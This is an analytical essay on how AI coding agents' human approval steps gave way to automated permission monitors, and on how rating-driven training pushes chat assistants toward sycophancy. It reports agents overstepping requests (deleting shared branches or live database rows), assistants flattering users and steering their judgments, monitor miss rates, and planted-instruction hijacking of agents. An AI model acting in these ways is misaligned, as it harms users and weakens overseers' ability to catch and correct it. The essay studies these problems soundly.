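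Suppose a researcher takes 20 minutes to check each finished task and notices every failure. The researcher would find one failure per 27 minutes of checking on the inference code and one per 95 minutes on the monitoring tasks. If agents succeeded 99% of the time on either, finding one failure would take more than 33 hours, and a manager might reasonably ask whether the failures were bad enough to justify the time. Some failures, such as a program that won't start, are obvious without a check, so counting them makes checking look more useful than it is.

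Google's figures look more favourable to human involvement, though they are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which human developers then review. In one complex code migration, agents and engineers together worked six times as fast as a year earlier. Keeping people involved didn't prevent a large gain, but nobody reported how fast the agents would have been alone, or how much code they would have broken.

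*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure includes changes where the person helped only slightly, so it doesn't show how many would have failed without help.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that people remain involved in AI research and development even where AI has taken over some components, and it found no significant acceleration of the whole process. If people are the slow part, a lab racing its competitors has a strong reason to remove them. But computing power also limits research, as OpenAI points out, and removing reviewers wouldn't ease that limit.

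### How the cost varies by task

Checking takes little time when a machine can do most of it. A programmer who sees that a change passed several hundred tests may need only a minute to approve it. Tests also run faster on faster machines, so review time can fall along with the agent's working time, and *s* stays small.

Mathematics has a similar tool in formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. OpenAI released formal versions of many of the proofs in its October collection of AI-generated mathematics. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, just as someone has to decide what the software tests should cover.

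However, a vendor may remove the person from the process even when checking takes little effort. If the tests catch nearly every error, human approval adds little, and the vendor can raise output by replacing it with an automated permission check.

The pressure to skip human review is probably greatest where review is slow and mistakes surface late. An agent might write a 40-page analysis of a contract in two minutes, while a lawyer needs an afternoon to check it. The law firm could deliver the analysis the same morning by skipping the check, and a client might not discover a missed clause for years. The firm would notice the time saved immediately, but it may never connect the later loss to the missing review.

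OpenAI's mathematics release is a milder example of output being produced faster than it is checked. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others that day. Outside mathematicians could examine this work and the company could correct it in public, but most contract analyses never get that kind of attention.

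Slow checks are more likely to survive competition where the work has no value without them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as a new bottleneck in science, now that AI agents can help researchers generate and pursue ideas. A drug company can ask an agent for a thousand candidate molecules, but it can't sell any until it has tested them. Removing a scientist from the approval process wouldn't remove the wait for the experiment, and might lengthen it if the scientist had been weeding out candidates that weren't worth testing.

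Setting goals takes less time than any other form of human control. Writing an instruction takes a few minutes, and an agent has nothing to do without one. In Anthropic's coding sessions, people kept most of the planning and left the details to Claude. OpenAI likewise reports that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write, and that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

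People may not keep their advantage in ideas either. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, they credited them to people, but they said that its coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage would last. If agents get better at choosing what to work on, people could still set the goals, but their instructions might become broader and leave more choices to the agents.

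Setting the goal also gives a person less control than checking the work. In an example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI recounts, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Answering takes the engineer a few seconds if the answer is always yes. To catch a mistake that the tests missed, the engineer would have to read the repair, which could take longer than Claude took to write it.

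## What has happened to approval steps in AI coding agents?

Programmers who use Claude Code used to answer a question like that engineer's before nearly every command, and nearly always said yes. This is the best-documented case of an approval step in a commercial AI product. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, has published how often people approved, how they got around the prompts, and what happened when a second AI system took over the approvals. The company benefits when people use the product more, so its figures need some care.

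### Clicking through

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it. Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before each edit and command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its March 2026 launch notice for a replacement.

Users rarely refused approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March, reports that users accepted 93% of them, which the company attributed to approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a beginners' guide on a Taiwanese programming forum, timwei (2026) recalls a joke that programmers had become "Yes engineers", whose job was to press yes after every step.

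A high approval rate could also mean that the commands were fine. People's efforts to avoid the prompts are more telling. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, almost half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed altogether, although the approval step was still the default.

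### What experienced users did instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Someone who approves each command can refuse at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

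That is plausible, but the study doesn't follow a typical user from novice to expert. It covered people who signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which need more correction.

Not every interruption catches a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even these users don't interrupt in more than 90% of turns. The study didn't measure how many turns contained errors,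 so we can't tell whether they interrupt too rarely.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic described these stops as an important kind of oversight.

The company also argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. An AI vendor has a commercial reason to prefer that approach. The February figures couldn't show whether the company was right, because they measured what people clicked and not how many dangerous actions people caught.

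### A second model takes over

Auto mode, the replacement that Anthropic launched in March, checks permissions automatically. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, since programmers can review and reverse the edits later. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which reviews the user's request and the agent's planned action. This model is supposed to block anything that would destroy data, send it to outsiders or go beyond the request.

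In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Auto mode should block that deletion. The agent then receives the reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

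In early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the work of Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It was meant mainly for people who had already turned the approval prompts off.

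Auto mode began as an opt-in preview on one plan, and Anthropic recommended running it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. Less than five months later, on 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to timwei, the remaining plans, including those for large companies, followed on 25 September. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps, so people who had never used a coding agent would get it too.

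The old approval step still exists. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (documentation as of late November) lists it as Manual mode, one key press away from auto mode. Organisations that have applied the settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Everyone else has to choose it, and when they do, the permission prompts for commands include an option to approve and switch to auto mode.

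### The August evidence

Anthropic reported an experiment to justify the new default. It involved 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm, and the vendor recorded who approved it.

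Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both the tester and the automated check had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check stopped alone. For these testers, adding an approval step to the automated check would have caused hundreds more interruptions with almost no extra protection.

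Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Perhaps they were already used to approving prompts in their own work, didn't understand the command, or weren't worried about a project that wasn't theirs.

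That last possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than a tester with nothing to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result may not apply to subtler ones. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that false alarms are rare, at least in Anthropic's own work.

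Still, the testers would have had to do more than six times better to match the automated check. Most people probably wouldn't improve that much by working on their own code, though the most careful might.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Unlike the experiment's evidence, this comes from real work, but the users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems.

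The commercial evidence has a similar problem. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) than people who didn't. That means the people who didn't use it submitted 20% fewer (1/1.25 = 0.8), which would be a large disadvantage if the approval step caused the whole difference. But teams that already hand long tasks to agents have the most to gain from auto mode, so they would probably adopt it first, and they would submit more code even without it. The count also includes pull requests that contain bad code.

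### OpenAI's coding agent

OpenAI adopted much the same design a month after Anthropic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the choices that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had in April. In the default mode, Codex could read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what a program can reach. It needed the user's approval to do anything outside those limits. In Full Access mode, it needed no approval. Auto-review, the new option, sent approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user.

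The company illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to Auto-review, which refused them, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to Auto-review, which refused them, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, a person answered three requests instead of the 720 they would have had to answer under the default mode. Trębacz and colleagues explained the change much as Anthropic did, saying that frequent prompts frustrate people into switching to Full Access and losing all protection.

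The two original defaults were less alike. Claude Code asked about every command, while Codex asked only about those that crossed the boundary of the sandbox, about 7% of the total in OpenAI's illustration. Codex users still made an important decision when they set the boundary, but they didn't have to repeat it hundreds of times. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits of this kind, which users still controlled in November. These limits work even if nobody is paying attention, so they are a more reliable form of control than approval prompts, though a cruder one. A sandbox can keep an agent out of a folder, but it can't distinguish a file deletion the user wanted from one they didn't.

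The companies now compete on how well their automated checks work. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try to hijack both agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, but 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about the checks themselves, because Anthropic's latest models were hijacked in only 0.09% of the attempts with no check at all. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. Even so, a vendor that advertises such results has a reason to improve them, whereas no vendor advertises how carefully its users read approval prompts.

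### Did competition remove human control?

Competition is one possible explanation for this change. The approval step slowed the product down, users showed through their settings that they disliked it, and the vendor made it optional within months. A rival made a similar change at about the same time. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses, which removed a reason to stay with manual approval, and it promoted the change by citing 25% more pull requests.

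If that is what happened, the selection took place inside the company, when it chose the default. The August announcement contains no figures on customers leaving for another agent, but the theory could still hold even if none left, since a company can respond to the threat of losing customers before it loses any. But the same events would have followed if the company had cared only about safety and had seen the 13.6% figure.

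The alternative account is that a safer form of control replaced one that had mostly stopped working, and that people kept control where they could still use it. The first claim is well supported. By the time the default changed, the approval prompts had become control in name only for all but a careful minority of users, who now have to change a setting.

The evidence that control moved elsewhere is weaker. The best of it is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the agent's next steps in ordinary language, so it makes sense that people read them. But a rejection can mean only that the user wants another draft, since the button for it reads "No, keep planning". Users also have to turn planning mode on, and choosing the first option on the approval screen normally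 switches the agent to auto mode for the rest of the work.

People can read a plan closely and still adopt the agent's preferences. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used a coding agent to study data and recommend a policy. Four of the decisions involved had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

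Both answers were defensible, so the analysts weren't making mistakes, and some may have had no strong view. The trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad plan, but it does suggest that people who approve plans have less influence over the work than they think. Anthropic designed the automated check never to see the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A person who approves a plan has little except those explanations to go on.

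Interruptions are harder to judge, because the February figures predate auto mode. Somebody has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. The engineering teams at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, run research agents overnight in auto mode and look at the finished code in the morning. Even people at their desks can't follow everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produce.

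Much of users' control may therefore have moved from approving actions to reviewing the finished code. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they still often approved some kind of action without a close look. For ordinary programming, this is a reasonable way to use limited attention. But although a later review can reject bad code, it can't restore a database that the agent has already deleted.

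Support for clarifying questions seems to have declined. In February, Anthropic encouraged other developers to train their models to ask them. By late November, its documentation stated that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask them, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This change is harder to defend as a safety improvement than the end of the permission prompts. Nobody has shown that people answer clarifying questions carelessly, and the automated check can only block an action; it can't find out which of two things the user wanted.

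Removing the old prompts probably made most users safer and took away little of their real control. Competition may well have hastened the removal, but the prompts were a bad design to begin with. Losing plans, questions and interruptions would be more serious, and nobody has run an equivalent of the paid-tester experiment on those.

A middle course would have been to send every refusal to the user. In OpenAI's illustration, Auto-review refused seven actions out of 10,000, and Codex found its own way around four of them. Sending all seven to the user would have added only four questions, which would have taken little time to answer. It is unclear whether people would read seven rare warnings more carefully than 720 routine ones. It is a bad sign that testers caught only 17% early in their sessions, but they were facing routine prompts and had no second model to flag the unusual ones.

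### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that too many prompts are only part of the problem. They also argue that overseeing current AI agents, because of how they are designed, wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

They argue that a programmer using an agent has to finish a task and supervise the agent at the same time. Proper supervision requires keeping track of the agent's plan, tools and past actions, and this information arrives faster than anyone can read it. People cope by using shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice and gradually become worse at spotting errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation,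 in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as the machine becomes more capable.

They add a feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People would then scrutinise both even less. A fall in the rejection rate for plans might therefore mean only that Claude had become more persuasive.

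The paper is a position paper that gathers other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation or on chatbots. The paid-tester experiment supports the paper's claim about attention, which fell within a single session, but does not show whether skills decline over months. The February study points slightly the other way, since the most experienced users interrupted more, although they may have been a different sort of person to begin with.

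Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies but discuss the costs of only two. They note that users may dislike friction, and that monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance, which reviewers may learn to game. The other costs in the table are inferences from what each remedy requires.

| Remedy | What it might mean for a coding agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The programmer writes down an approach before seeing the agent's plan | Slower work, and users may prefer a rival without it |
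| Decision design | The agent asks only about consequential actions and groups related changes for one review | Somebody has to decide in advance what is consequential, and may get it wrong |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches | Surveillance, and reviewers who work to the measure |
| Training and exercises | Programmers regularly write code without the agent | Paid hours at a lower output |
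| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | More staff, and time for each new reviewer to learn the task |
| Role design | The reviewer has the right expertise and gains nothing from approving | A second person's salary |

None of these means asking before every command. Decision design is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic have built. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but only to supplement human review and only for matters that don't need judgment. Auto mode replaces human review of individual actions, and that requires judging what the user meant to allow.

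Decision design is also the remedy most likely to survive competition, because it saves time. Practice without the agent reduces output. One unassisted day in a five-day week reduces the week's output by 10% if the agent doubles a programmer's output, and by 18% if the agent multiplies it by ten. The better the agent, the more output an employer gives up to keep its staff able to check the agent's work, and the benefit may not show until something goes badly wrong.

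Rotations, shifts and separate reviewers also need an employer to organise them. A programmer working alone on a Pro plan does the work, approves it and deals with the result, and has nobody to hand over to. For that person, the vendor's default settings mostly determine how much friction there is and when the agent stops.

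## Do users prefer assistants that leave judgment to them?

A chat assistant has few approval steps to remove, because most of what it does is talk. Whether it leaves judgment to the user depends mainly on how its developer trained it. Suppose someone asks, "Should I cut off my brother?" The assistant can say yes and draft the message, or it can ask what happened and what the user wants from the relationship. The user sees only one of these replies and may never know the other was possible. Users' ratings help determine which one the assistant learns to give.

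### How ratings select replies

Once a model has learned to imitate good answers, companies usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. ChatGPT's scores come from several reward signals, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

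People cannot score every reply, so developers collect a sample of human ratings and use it to train a preference model, which predicts how people would rate the rest. This process meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection: replies vary, the assistant retains what earlier training rewarded, and replies that people like displace others.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in an assistant's behavior. Suppose raters prefer the drafted message to the question about the brother 55 times out of 100, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the draft by 55/45. An assistant that started out giving the two replies equally often would give the draft 88% of the time after ten rounds. The 45% who preferred the question would rarely get it. A 55-to-45 preference corresponds to *s* = 0.18 in the market-share model, but a company can run many rounds of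 training in one quarter. Real training is more complicated because companies combine several signals and usually limit how far a model can drift from its starting point.

### What Claude users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma led the study at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes:

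- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms a belief that it should question, for example that technical glitches prove somebody is spying on the user.
- Value judgment distortion: the user leaves moral verdicts to the assistant, for example by asking whether a partner is "toxic" and accepting the answer.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

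An AI model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three at that level, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million such conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The other two were rarer at that level but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

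Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't just reflect generous ratings from people who talk about relationships.

Approval fell when users recognised that something had gone wrong. Some sent a message Claude had written and came back to say they regretted it. Conversations with signs of this kind of harm scored well below average, but those in which users had adopted a false belief scored above average. Most of these users went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

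The ratings don't show that users preferred these conversations to an alternative, because nobody saw one. A user who liked hearing Claude's verdict on a partner might have liked a few good questions just as much. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give them, and each covered a whole conversation, not just the verdict or script. The data do show that getting a verdict or a script doesn't generally put people off.

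A company also doesn't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large batches. If the model favoured verdicts and scripts, their share of the winning replies should have risen with batch size, but it barely changed.

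On these prompts, *s* was close to zero, meaning the preference model showed little preference for or against replies that left judgment to the user. But the AI grader that sorted the replies was unreliable. It sometimes put two replies with the same advice in different categories because one added a phrase like "but you know best", which may return the decision to the user in name only.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around the release of the Claude 4 models. In Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark, those models scored far below their predecessors on keeping a distance from users. Selection by ratings could produce this pattern, but so could a change in who uses Claude or who rates it. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

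### Experiments with an alternative

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A person who asks for advice and hears only agreement gets nothing to help them judge, though the assistant may seem to respect their judgment by going along with it. Several experiments have compared sycophantic assistants with others, a comparison that the thumbs data did not allow.

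Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and the forum decided that they had. On average, eleven AI models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases.

In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI assistant for eight rounds. The assistant was randomly assigned to treat the person's behaviour as justified or unjustified. People who got the agreeable assistant rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to make amends. A second experiment, in which 804 people read a hypothetical dispute and a single AI reply, found the same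 9% difference in rated quality and 13% difference in inclination to use the assistant again.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and had a three-turn chat with each of three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged them. When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

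Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a small difference in the opposite direction. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money or how much tax somebody owed. People said which way they were leaning and then, for most decisions, chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

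These results conflict less than they seem to, because each experiment compared the sycophantic assistant with something different.

| Experiment | Alternative to the sycophantic assistant | Which one people liked more |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that treats the user as being in the wrong | The sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One that stays neutral and one that argues back | The sycophantic one |
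| Conlon and Schwardmann | One that agrees about as much as commercial chatbots do | The ordinary one, by a little |

The ordinary chatbot in the last experiment was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. So people may like agreement up to roughly the amount that companies already supply and slightly dislike any more, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. If they are right, competition gives companies little reason to make assistants either more or less sycophantic.

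The tasks also differed. Many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had a correct answer and a cash bonus for getting close to it, so agreement with a bad guess cost people money. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister has no correct answer to check against. But the study also included moral choices, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

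A third possibility is that flattery that is pleasant for three messages might become tiresome with longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this in a separate three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than participants who used the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Three weeks may be too short for people to tire of an assistant or to connect it with how they feel about their friends.

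Of these alternatives, the neutral assistant in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to leaving judgment to the user. Cheng and colleagues' disagreeable assistant gave a verdict, just as the agreeable one did, and the ordinary chatbot took the user's side. In the Ibrahim study, the neutral and challenging assistants together received the remaining 45.4% of the votes. This is the most direct evidence on whether people prefer assistants that leave judgment to them, and it suggests that most don't, at least in short chats about personal problems.

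However, the researchers made the assistant neutral by having a second AI step remove any affirming language from its replies, so people who rejected it may have missed the sympathy rather than the agreement. The researchers didn't test an assistant that offered sympathy while leaving the judgment to the user, for example by telling someone that a quarrel sounds painful and then asking what they want to do about it. Such an assistant might have done much better.

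An assistant that leans towards the user's view can still improve decisions. People who initially leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting with the ordinary chatbot than without a chat. They also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot still raising points people had overlooked. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no moderating effect, which is a reason to worry about any process that makes assistants agree with users more than they do now.

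### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI accidentally gave its own users such a push. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

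OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

User feedback also failed to expose the finished model's sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update because of the positive reaction. OpenAI said the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the team responsible for the model's tone did warn that it was too sycophantic, but was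 overruled because data showed that users came back more often.

The A/B tests seem to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy. But the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and gave it fresher data, and users may have liked those changes. They could also discuss anything, including the personal matters where people most welcome agreement.

Soon after the full release, many users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, although a small group of users had approved of it earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that a person who receives a single compliment can't tell that everybody else is getting one too, and the compliment loses its value when people compare replies.

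This kind of correction probably works only when the sycophancy is blatant. Conlon and Schwardmann sent identical opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. A user would have to see what the assistant tells someone who leans the other way to notice this bias.

Public pressure can also push towards sycophancy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. VentureBeat reported that many users found the new model's manner jarring, and according to The Decoder, users objected so strongly to losing GPT-4o that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Some of these subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model (OpenAI, 2026), so not all were asking for flattery.

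OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. The low figure is weak evidence about demand for an agreeable assistant, because people had to pay for GPT-4o and select it over the default. OpenAI had also begun to let users choose the tone of its newer models, which probably satisfied some of those who missed GPT-4o.

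In both episodes OpenAI released a less agreeable model than some of its users wanted, so ratings alone don't determine what a company releases. OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to block releases over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. But The Decoder reports that the key measures of ChatGPT's success are daily and weekly return rates. A product team that has to raise those rates will find it hard to reject a model that does so.

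### Is deferring a choice?

Users who defer to an assistant may still be exercising judgment, since deciding whom to trust is itself a decision. People defer to doctors, accountants and well-informed friends. Someone who lets an assistant choose a restaurant may prefer to spend the time on something else. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. In their framework, deference disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit their values. They also allow that the high approval ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

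Carina Prunkl distinguishes between a person's capacity to pursue goals and the authenticity of those goals. A tenant who can't find the words for a letter to a landlord gains capacity by letting an assistant write it. But if the letter threatens legal action that the tenant never wanted, the goal is no longer the tenant's own. Delegating can therefore increase a person's control in one respect and reduce it in another. Which effect matters more depends on whether the tenant reads the letter before sending it.

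Deference is hardest to defend when people misunderstand what they are choosing. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic assistant with words such as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who got the critical one. A person who mistakes encouragement for an impartial opinion has not chosen what kind of help they want, unlike someone who knowingly picks an assistant for encouragement.

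Still, a preference for agreement isn't always a mistake. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions on ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum from the second half of 2025. Some users who were dealing with trauma or isolation deliberately sought affirmation. Others found the praise irritating, tested the assistant with bad ideas to see whether it would object, and wrote instructions to make it more critical. Both groups seem to have known what they wanted. However, people who post about sycophancy aren't typical users, and most people may never have thought about it.

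To separate a momentary preference from a considered one, researchers would need to ask people at different times and with different information, for example by having users rate the same conversation again a month later, when they know how the quarrel ended. If agreeable replies lost their advantage in the second ratings, the original ratings mostly measured how the conversation felt. The Claude users who regretted sending a message suggest that this could happen, but they were few, and researchers know only about those who came back and said so.

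Researchers could also repeat Ibrahim and colleagues' three-way choice, but first tell people which assistant tends to agree with everyone. If most people still chose that assistant, the case for respecting their preference would be much stronger.

A third approach would let users choose a style in advance, which might also appeal to people who want to adjust the algorithms they use. Suppose someone asks for frank criticism in January, then gives a thumbs-down to every critical reply in February. Training on those ratings would satisfy only the February preference. The January preference isn't necessarily wiser, since people can overestimate how much criticism helps them. But the company has to ask users what style they want to find out that the two preferences conflict.

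Data on return visits are easier to collect than any of this, but they are a poor substitute, since people may come back because the advice worked or because they no longer feel able to decide without it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

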